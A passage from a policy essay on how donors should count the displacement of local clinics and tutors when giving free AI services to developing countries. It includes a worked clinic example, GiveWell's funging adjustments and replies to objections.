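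A donor of AI could write a similar determination in a few pages. It would record who provides the service now and what they charge, how much of the local market the AI could take at its planned size, and which hiring or training plans the government might change. It would state what evidence would make the donor change course, such as a 10% fall in tutors' fees. As a rough equivalent of the storage requirement, the donor would assess whether the country has the internet connections to run the AI and the staff to check it.

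GAO's findings suggest that a determination needs someone to enforce it. A donor could withhold licences until someone outside the project team had confirmed that the document was complete. Evaluators should also check later whether its predictions were right. In December 2016, USAID began requiring something similar for emergency food projects planned to last ten months or more. Its partners had to monitor market prices, report any unexpected effects and explain what they had changed in response.

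### Adjusting for what other funders do

GiveWell, an American organisation that researches and recommends charities, already adjusts its estimates for how other funders might respond to a grant. It calls the response "leverage" when a grant leads others to spend more on a programme (crowding in) and "funging", from fungible, when it leads them to spend less (crowding out). GiveWell estimates how likely each response is and what the other funders' money would otherwise have achieved.

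Suppose a donor gives clinics $1 million worth of free AI, and the government then moves $300,000 from the health ministry's budget to schools. The displacement rate for health money is 0.3. But the schools gain that money, so if a dollar does two-thirds as much good there as in clinics, the net loss is equivalent to only $100,000 of clinic spending. If there is a 50% chance that the government will move the money, the evaluator should subtract $50,000 from the grant's estimated benefit.

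The same reasoning limits the credit donors can claim for crowding in. If the AI project instead persuades the government to move $300,000 from schools to clinics, the clinics gain $300,000 but the schools lose what that money would have bought. At the same two-thirds rate, the net gain is worth $100,000 of clinic spending, so a donor who claimed to have "unlocked" $300,000 would be claiming three times the actual gain.

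GiveWell's method suits free AI well because how governments will respond to free AI is uncertain, and the method requires evaluators to write down how likely they think each response is. The method adjusts only for other funders, though, so it counts a ministry that cuts its nursing budget but not a private clinic that loses its patients.

### An example of a full account

An evaluation could subtract the value of the private services that a free AI service displaces. Suppose the AI service provides 1,000 consultations in a district in a year, each worth $10 after subtracting what it costs to provide. A donor who counted only these consultations would report a benefit of $10,000. But suppose 300 of them replace consultations at a local private clinic that were each worth $8 after the clinic's costs. Subtracting that lost $2,400 leaves a net benefit of $7,600.

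The clinic would have given 2,000 other consultations that year. Losing the fees from 300 patients may force it to close, and the evaluators put the chance of that at 10%. If it closed at the start of the year, the district would lose those 2,000 consultations, worth $16,000, on top of the $2,400. A 10% chance of that is an expected loss of $1,600, so the benefit falls to $6,000.

Suppose the free service ends after a year. If the clinic has closed, it stays shut for a second year because its staff have found other work. The loss in that year is 2,300 consultations rather than 2,000, because the 300 patients who had switched to the AI would now have gone back to the clinic. Those 2,300 consultations are worth $18,400, so a 10% chance of losing them costs $1,840. The expected benefit is then $4,160, less than half of what the donor first reported.

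| What the evaluation counts | Change | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 free consultations | +$10,000 | $10,000 |
| 300 local consultations replaced | −$2,400 | $7,600 |
| 10% chance that the clinic closes | −$1,600 | $6,000 |
| 10% chance that it is still shut in the second year | −$1,840 | $4,160 |

The displacement rate also depends on how much the evaluators include. It is 0.3 if they count only the patients who switched, 0.5 with the risk of closure, and 0.73 with the second year. None of these figures is wrong, but a donor who publishes one should explain what it covers.

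The service is still worth having in this example, and would do more harm than good only if the chance of closure were above about 22%. That break-even figure may be more useful than the $4,160, because a ministry can judge whether a 22% risk is realistic without knowing the exact chance. The risk is probably well below 22% for a clinic with plenty of savings and other patients, but it might not be for one that was already behind on its rent.

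Some of the account's assumptions make the loss look too large. One is that all of the clinic's patients would go without care if it closed. If half of them found equally good care elsewhere, the expected benefit would be $5,880. The AI might also send patients to the clinic. If it led to 150 extra visits in the first year by people who needed an examination, those would add $1,200 and make closure less likely. But the account also leaves out any trainees who would have learned at the clinic, which makes the loss look too small. Evaluators can't estimate these effects from the AI's usage records, so they need to ask patients where they went and ask clinics whom they were training.

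### Objections to counting displacement

Counting displacement could delay services that save lives. If a diagnostic tool would prevent 20 deaths a year in a district, waiting six months for a survey of local clinics could result in ten preventable deaths. The Center for Global Development warns that a "purely precautionary stance" could stifle AI innovation. It proposes letting developers experiment, then requiring strict safeguards once a threat or harm becomes apparent. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* similarly advises funders not to demand impact evaluations too early in a product's development.

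Most of the measurements described above don't require anyone to wait for the service. Researchers can list local suppliers and copy hiring plans while engineers are installing the software. Large programmes can't start everywhere at once, so Horizon1000, for example, could use a lottery to decide which clinics go first without slowing the programme as a whole. If a lottery would put healthy districts ahead of needy ones, the donor could hold it among equally needy clinics. Even urgent aid can include a check of this kind. GAO found that USAID had documented its Bellmon determination for all six emergency food projects that GAO sampled, but those documents relied largely on the World Food Programme's own assurance that it complied, and GAO didn't assess whether the assurance was right.

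AI also changes faster than a long trial can follow. IDinsight, a development research organisation, suggests starting with an impact evaluation as a baseline, then running quick tests of each new version and another full evaluation once enough has changed. Surveys of local suppliers fit this approach because they measure the combined effect of all the versions people have used, so they remain useful after the developer replaces the model.

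Another objection is that counting displacement favours the people and firms already providing a service. Private tutors could use a survey of their losses to lobby against a free AI tutor that helps far more children than they do. People who might later start businesses with the help of AI can't lobby, because they don't yet know they will start them. The Bellmon rule is open to this criticism because it protects local production and marketing without weighing the gain to consumers. A strict reading of the rule might have kept wheat out of Ethiopia in 1999, although cheap wheat seems to have helped most of the poorest households.

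A full account is much less biased towards incumbents because it includes the benefits to users. In the clinic example, the free service had a positive value even after every deduction. The account also doesn't treat the clinic's lost income as a loss in itself. It subtracts only the value of the care that patients no longer get, minus what the clinic spent to provide it. If tutors' fees fall, families keep the money, so the evaluation should record the families' gain as well as the tutors' loss. Officials may still pay most attention to the losses, because a closed clinic is easier to notice than small improvements across a thousand consultations.

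Critics can also object that the long-run figures are guesswork. Nobody knows whether the chance that the clinic closes is 2% or 20%, and an evaluator who extended the account to ten years could get almost any answer. Economists have long faced the same problem with infant industries, as Melitz's discussion of the Mill–Bastable test shows. An evaluator should therefore separate what has happened from what might happen. Researchers can count the 300 consultations that moved from the clinic to the AI. The second year of closure is a forecast, so the evaluator should also report the result without it.

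Leaving out the forecast amounts to assuming that the clinic had no chance of closing, which is usually a worse guess than the forecast. Evaluators can also improve their forecasts over time. If they record a 10% chance of closure for each of 200 clinics and 50 close, they can use a higher figure next time, after allowing for clinics that would have closed anyway.

The last objection is that the recipients should decide. A Rwandan minister can weigh the interests of nurses and patients better than a foundation in Seattle can, and a mother who prefers a free chatbot to a paid clinic has presumably considered what is best for her child. It would be patronising for a donor to withhold AI from people who want it in order to protect a tutor they no longer want to hire. The Bellmon determination is a poor model here because American officials make it.

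This is a good argument about who should decide, but it doesn't make measurement less useful. The mother can't know that her choice and those of several hundred neighbours may together close the clinic she will need when her child breaks an arm. The minister has more information but may care more about this year's budget than about who will train nurses in ten years. Giving the minister the figures leaves the decision with the minister, where it belongs, and publishing them lets nurses, patients and local firms challenge the decision. A donor could also pay a local university to collect the data, which would leave some people in the country better able to evaluate the next free service.
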